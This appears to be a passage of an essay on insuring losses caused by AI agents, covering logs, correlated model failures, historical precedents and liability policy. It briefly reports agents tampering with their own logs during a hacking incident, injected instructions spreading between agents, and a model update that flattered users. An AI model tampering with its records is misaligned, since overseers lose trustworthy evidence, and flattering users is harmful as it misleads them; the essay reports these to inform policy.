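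In the simulation, an underwriter's popularity was also a poor guide to its financial soundness. An underwriter that failed to recognise any risky job charged very low premiums, attracted 82% of users and finished $67,483 in debt. Its users' losses fell by as much as 91% because the simulated underwriter kept paying after its money had run out. A real one would have gone bankrupt and left its customers without cover.

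Hua, Peng and colleagues conclude that estimating risk is harder than arranging the payments. Xu and colleagues found that a similar premium covered costs in at most 4.5% of their simulated portfolios, because it included nothing extra for rare, large losses. But the Agentic Risk Standard doesn't require any particular premium, so an underwriter could use its escrow and collateral system with Xu and colleagues' formula.

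### Who keeps the log

All these designs need an accurate log. An agent may try to tamper with its own log, and Greenblatt (2026) reports that some agents did so during a hacking incident. Someone else therefore has to keep the log where the agent can't change it.

Checking an agent's actions in advance and keeping a tamper-evident record doesn't have to slow the agent down much. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that doing both typically added 8.3 milliseconds. But many developers haven't taken more basic precautions. The same researchers found 617 security problems in six prominent open-source projects.

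Even if the agent can't access the log, the provider can leave it incomplete. Hua and colleagues assume that the provider installs the recording software correctly on every tool. If the provider skips a tool, the agent can use that tool without creating any evidence. The provider has a financial reason to skip tools, because it pays when the log shows a violation.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system, Recourse, that handles claims differently depending on who signed the evidence. It can pay automatically if the company that hosts the damaged database signs a record of what happened, or if anyone can check the facts publicly. If only the agent's operator signed, the claim goes to an arbitrator. The distinction is sensible, but the researchers haven't yet connected Recourse to a hosting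 company that signs such records. They ran their own test databases, so their evidence was only of the kind that requires arbitration.

Recourse tries to restore damaged data before it pays anyone. It covers only losses that the parties can limit and measure in advance, which excludes leaked data, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation. In repeated simulations, it reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8% on average, compared with a system that only restored data.

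In one set of these results, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Although the system was designed to pay claims, more than half of the reduction (1,332 units) came from preventing harm by refusing to run some of the actions. Payouts accounted for the other 1,198 units.

The system also depends on outsiders to challenge inflated claims. When nobody did, the uncompensated harm was about five times as high.

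### Who reads the log

An execution trace can contain customers' emails, contracts and medical details. In Hua and colleagues' design, the provider keeps the full log and only its fingerprints are published. The verifier sees the log only if the user files a challenge. Even then, the provider might avoid revealing the log by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving the result of a check without revealing the data.

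Trace-economic underwriting requires much more access if the insurer wants to prevent losses. The insurer has to follow each task as it happens and know what the customer's assets are worth. The customer could run the scoring rules on its own computers and send the insurer only the scores, but the insurer would then have to trust the customer's software.

Some customers may refuse to share that much. A hospital might let a verifier read the log of one disputed task but not let an insurer watch every task its agents perform. The insurer could compensate the hospital if an agent deleted a patient record, but it couldn't stop the agent from deleting it.

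## Losses that hit many agents at once

An insurer can afford to pay for one deleted database because most of its customers don't lose a database in the same year. A correlated loss, in which one cause harms many customers at once, is much more dangerous. Three model developers account for over 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could bring claims from most of an insurer's customers in the same week.

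### What the agents share

In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the update about a week later because many people found that it flattered users. If a similar update made customer service agents too ready to agree that customers can return a sofa after 90 days, one furniture shop could lose $200,000. An insurer covering 1,000 shops with the same loss would owe $200 million, even though none of the shops had changed its agent.

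Trout and colleagues describe other ways that losses could hit many agents at once. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing that agents run on. Researchers have found a flaw that could leak customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce, and have shown that malicious instructions can spread from one agent to another. A court ruling that expands liability could raise every deployer's expected claims. Agents could also trigger one another's actions, as trading programs do in a flash crash. None of these has yet caused a major loss.

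The risk is lower because model developers run several families of models with different weaknesses, and most companies that build agents keep a second developer's model as a backup. A backup works well when the main model stops responding, which everyone notices, but it is much less useful when that model keeps giving plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

### Why more customers don't help

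Xu and colleagues use a simple model to show that selling more policies doesn't remove this risk. A shared failure happens in a given year with probability *q*. Customers' losses are otherwise independent, and they average *a* in an ordinary year and *b* in a year with a shared failure.

The variance of the insurer's average loss per customer has two parts. One comes from luck among customers within a year, and it shrinks as the number of customers grows. The other comes from not knowing which kind of year it will be. The long-run mean is *qb* + (1 − *q*)*a*. An ordinary year falls below this mean by *q*(*b* − *a*), and a year with a shared failure exceeds it by (1 − *q*)(*b* − *a*). Squaring these distances and weighting them by their probabilities gives

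(1 − *q*) × *q*²(*b* − *a*)² + *q* × (1 − *q*)²(*b* − *a*)² = *q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *a*)²

The number of customers doesn't appear in the result, so the variance can never fall below this amount.

For example, let *q* be 1%, *b* be $1,000 and *a* be $10. The mean loss is 1% of $1,000 plus 99% of $10, or $19.90. The variance approaches 0.01 × 0.99 × $990², so the standard deviation approaches about $98.50. The table assumes that each customer has a 1% chance of losing $1,000 in an ordinary year, and that everyone loses $1,000 in a shared failure. In the middle column, each customer has the same overall risk, but there is no shared cause.

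| Customers | Standard deviation of average loss, independent losses | With a possible shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $139.66 | $139.66 |
| 100 | $13.97 | $99.00 |
| 10,000 | $1.40 | $98.51 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.14 | $98.50 |

An insurer with a million of these customers would pay about $10 million in an ordinary year and $1 billion in a bad one. A premium of $25 is well above the expected loss, but it would bring in only $25 million. Investors would have to put up the other $975 million in advance. If they wanted 8% a year more than a safe investment pays, the premium would have to rise to about $92, more than four times the expected loss, and many customers would rather go without cover than pay that.

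A global reinsurer can supply the capital more cheaply, because the same money can cover losses from hurricanes, earthquakes and faulty models, which rarely happen at the same time. That probably works for a $1 billion loss, but it works less well for a catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage, which Trout and colleagues think could also cause a deep economic slowdown. The reinsurer's investments would then lose value just when it needed to sell them to pay claims.

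### NotPetya and the war exclusion

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. Trout puts the insured losses at $3 billion.

The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, but its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the two sides settled in January 2024, the day before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS.

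Merck waited more than six years to settle its NotPetya claim, and insurers rewrote their policies. From January 2020, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, required its insurers to state in each policy whether it covered or excluded cyber losses. In August 2022 it told them to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, beginning in March 2023. After another attack like NotPetya, a company like Merck might find that its property policy excludes cyber attacks and its cyber policy excludes state-backed ones, so it would bear the loss itself.

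Trout cites NotPetya as evidence that insurers can price cyber catastrophes, since cyber insurers stayed very profitable in 2017. But Merck claimed for its NotPetya losses under property policies, so the cyber insurers' results don't include that claim. CSIS argues that cyber losses are easier to pool than AI losses because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others that run the same software. NotPetya doesn't fit that argument well either, because it did spread automatically.

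### Terrorism cover after 2001

Before 11 September 2001, ordinary American business policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. Trout reports that the attacks were then the most expensive event in insurance history, and that insurers paid $32.5 billion of the roughly $80 billion in damage. Insurers and reinsurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover as it had before.

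Lenders often require borrowers to have insurance, so the withdrawal of terrorism cover halted major construction projects and grounded aircraft. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer this cover. If the treasury secretary certifies an attack, the federal government pays most of the insurers' losses above a threshold. Insurers pay no premium for this in advance, although the government can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policies. Taxpayers therefore took over much of the risk that insurers had dropped.

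Insurers absorbed large losses in both disasters, but they wouldn't promise to absorb the next one. They could leave because most policies last only a year. An intermediary that covers losses caused by AI agents could also leave, and customers who depended on its cover would have little time to replace it.

### When the intermediary can't pay

An insurer can itself be judgment-proof. Suppose its customers all use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a model failure that would cost them $1 billion in total. The insurer has promised to cover the full loss but has only $200 million. It could halve the chance of a failure by spending $3 million a year to test each new version of the model before its customers switch to it.

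The tests would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, so they are worth doing. But the insurer can't lose more than its $200 million, so the tests save it only 0.5% of that, or $1 million. In the monitoring condition, the most the insurer can lose therefore replaces the loss it has promised to cover. Customers bear the other $800 million, regardless of what their policies cover.

Competition can make this worse. In the earlier example with a million customers, an insurer that ignored shared failures could charge $15, make a $5 million profit in an ordinary year and pay it to shareholders. Customers would see a premium far below $92 and have no easy way to tell that the insurer couldn't survive a bad year.

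Trout expects an insurer to work hard to prevent a loss that threatens its survival, and regulators can take control before an insurer runs out of money. But both need to know that the danger exists. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents depend on the same model developers. A regulator that looked at 1,000 small policies for furniture shops might not notice that all the shops used the same model.

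Customers also bear any losses above their policy limits. CSIS reports that specialised AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

Card companies would face the same problem if they promised to pay for agents' mistakes. In the earlier American Express example, an agent made a million purchases a year, which led to 2,000 claims of $100 each, or $200,000 in total. If a faulty update made one purchase in five go wrong for a week, that week's claims alone would come to about $385,000. American Express could easily afford this for one agent, but if hundreds of agents ran on the same model, it might use its right to change the terms of its promise.

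### Excluding the model's mistakes

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures at the model developer for now. An insurer that did so could still cover a shop's own mistakes, such as giving its agent an outdated returns policy, without risking bankruptcy. The insurer would still have a reason to look for those mistakes, but no reason to spend $3 million on testing models. The shop would bear the loss from a faulty model, and developers' liability caps would usually stop the shop from recovering much.

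This exclusion is also hard to apply. If an agent promised customers the wrong returns period, the claims handler might have to ask the model the same questions without the shop's software, then check the shop's instructions and documents. That requires detailed logs, and Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify the work. The insurer could save $200,000 by blaming the model, while the shop would want to blame its own documents, so they could spend years arguing about the cause, as with Merck.

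### Insurers that belong to their customers

Trout would prefer the leading AI developers to insure each other through a mutual they own, as nuclear power companies did with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The members of an AI mutual would know more about models than an ordinary insurer, and they could repair the models. If they had to pay the whole $1 billion, they would gain $5 million a year from the $3 million tests. Each member would also have a reason to complain if another was careless.

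The weakness is the small number of members. Three developers can't spread a loss very widely, and a flaw in a technique they all use could hit all three. A disaster that frightened customers away from AI would also reduce the members' income just as they had to cover the losses. Members might also be lenient with each other, since a strict safety rule would delay their own products.

In *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, Afroze (2026) proposes larger mutual insurers modeled on those in shipping. A British law of 1854 exposed shipowners to new liabilities that ordinary insurers didn't want, so from 1855 the owners formed clubs to cover them. Twelve clubs now insure more than 90% of the world's large commercial ships. The clubs share claims above $10 million and together buy reinsurance that covers up to $3.1 billion per claim. Members have to meet safety standards, and a club can charge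 a careless owner more or refuse cover.

Afroze proposes separate pools for AI in finance, healthcare and human resources. AI vendors and the businesses that use their systems would have to join once they exceeded a certain size, such as 10,000 employment decisions a year. Victims could claim from a pool without proving fault, and the pool could then recover money from a negligent member. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover anything above that.

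This sharing works well if only one pool has a disaster. If a hiring system caused $300 million of harm, the human resources pool would pay the first $50 million and a third of the other $250 million, about $133 million in total. But if one faulty model cost all three pools $300 million each, each would pay its own $50 million and a third of the shared $750 million. That comes to $300 million, the same as it would have paid without sharing. Ships are a much better risk for a mutual than agents that use the same model, because ships mostly sink one at a time.

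Afroze's pools might still reduce ordinary losses, because they would inspect members and charge careful ones less. Peer pressure would probably be weaker than in a mutual with three members, since a business that paid a thousandth of each claim would have little reason to watch the others.

### Catastrophe bonds and government money

An insurer can also raise money for a disaster by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors pay in advance and earn high interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified event happens. The money is held in a trust, so it is available even if the insurer goes bankrupt. These bonds are expensive, and Trout and colleagues say they make up only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

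Bonds help more with payment than with monitoring. Suppose the insurer with $200 million sold bonds for the other $800 million. Its customers would get their full $1 billion after a shared failure, but testing models would still save the insurer only $1 million a year, while saving the bondholders $4 million. The bondholders could accept lower interest if the insurer ran the tests, but they would need someone to check that it had, and AI developers know far more about their models than bond investors do. Some economists hope bond prices would at least show how likely investors think a disaster is. Trout and colleagues doubt this could replace technical inspection.

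A free government backstop has the same effect on monitoring. Even an insurer with $2 billion would skip the tests if the government covered all losses above $200 million. Trout and colleagues call the American terrorism insurance programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard. A government could avoid this by charging for the backstop and giving a discount to insurers that run the tests. In the example, the tests would save the government $4 million a year, and the insurer needs $2 million more to make them worthwhile. A discount between $2 million and $4 million would therefore leave both better off, provided that the government could verify the tests.

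The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American law on nuclear accidents, is a better model than the terrorism programme. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, nuclear power companies together pay about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for losses above that, so each power company has a reason to care about safety at the others. According to Trout and colleagues, the government has made a small profit.

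CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar system for AI but to collect data on losses before authorising it. It warns that this is harder for AI than for nuclear power. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, whereas a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses that share no regulator. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and who certifies it, to avoid another dispute like Merck's.

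Refusing to create a government backstop may not remove the moral hazard, because companies may expect a rescue anyway. If the government explicitly promises a backstop, it can at least charge for it and set safety conditions.

### Compulsory insurance

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, similar to what is required for nuclear power. Trout agrees that a requirement could help but thinks a great deal depends on its design.

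| | Broad requirement | Narrow requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and deployers | A few leading developers |
| Which harms | Mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers can't exclude the named risks |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only financially strong outside insurers or a mutual |

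Trout expects the broad version to achieve little. Insurers would compete for customers, do only modest research and wait to learn the right price from claims. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. Google and Microsoft would insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would leave their incentives unchanged.

The narrow version would force an insurer to study disasters before they happen. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few would offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail for limits well above $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers form a joint company if the developers don't. At a 10% premium, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which the biggest developers could afford.

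Schwarcz and Wolff, drawing on the history of cyber insurance, object that nobody knows how to price such risks. Trout's best counterevidence comes from nuclear insurance. In 1981, researchers calculated from premiums that insurers expected serious reactor damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation. The estimate in the latest government-commissioned study at the time was once in 20,000 years, and a later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. However, reactors change much more slowly than AI models.

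Another worry is that insurers would lobby to limit liability, since this would reduce the claims they pay. Trout cites a study that found surprisingly little evidence that insurers influenced American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s. Trout is more concerned that private inspection would become an excuse not to build up expertise in government, and answers only that private inspection and government expertise can sometimes support each other. Another objection to all these plans comes from the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI is insurable will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialised market will grow as it did for cyber.

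Trout makes a good case for the narrow requirement over the broad one, but even the narrow one would do little for the 1,000 furniture shops. A developer's insurer would owe each shop no more than the cap in the developer's contract, even under a $2 billion policy. The requirement would do more for people who have no contract with the developer, such as the victims of an attack on a power grid.

### Proposals in 2026

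The value of compulsory insurance therefore depends on liability law, which American politicians debated for much of 2026. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, although there are few precedents on who pays when an agent causes harm (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help people sue AI developers with whom they have no contract (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senate negotiators have discussed a duty to design AI products to prevent catastrophic risks (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026).

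An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit lawsuits against AI developers over disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, if the developer had published safety reports and hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer with this protection would have less need for insurance, and its insurer would have less reason to inspect it.

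The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a template for state legislatures, comes closest to the liability rule Trout wants. It would make the largest developers strictly liable for catastrophes, including more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months, and would override liability caps in their contracts. Developers that contributed to the same model would be liable together, so each would have a reason to check the others' work.

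The template doesn't require developers to buy insurance, and it might prevent them from doing so. One clause cancels any contract that makes someone other than a leading developer indemnify a developer for this liability. It is meant to stop developers from passing the cost to their customers. But a liability insurer also promises to indemnify its policyholder, so a court that read the clause literally could cancel the insurance too.
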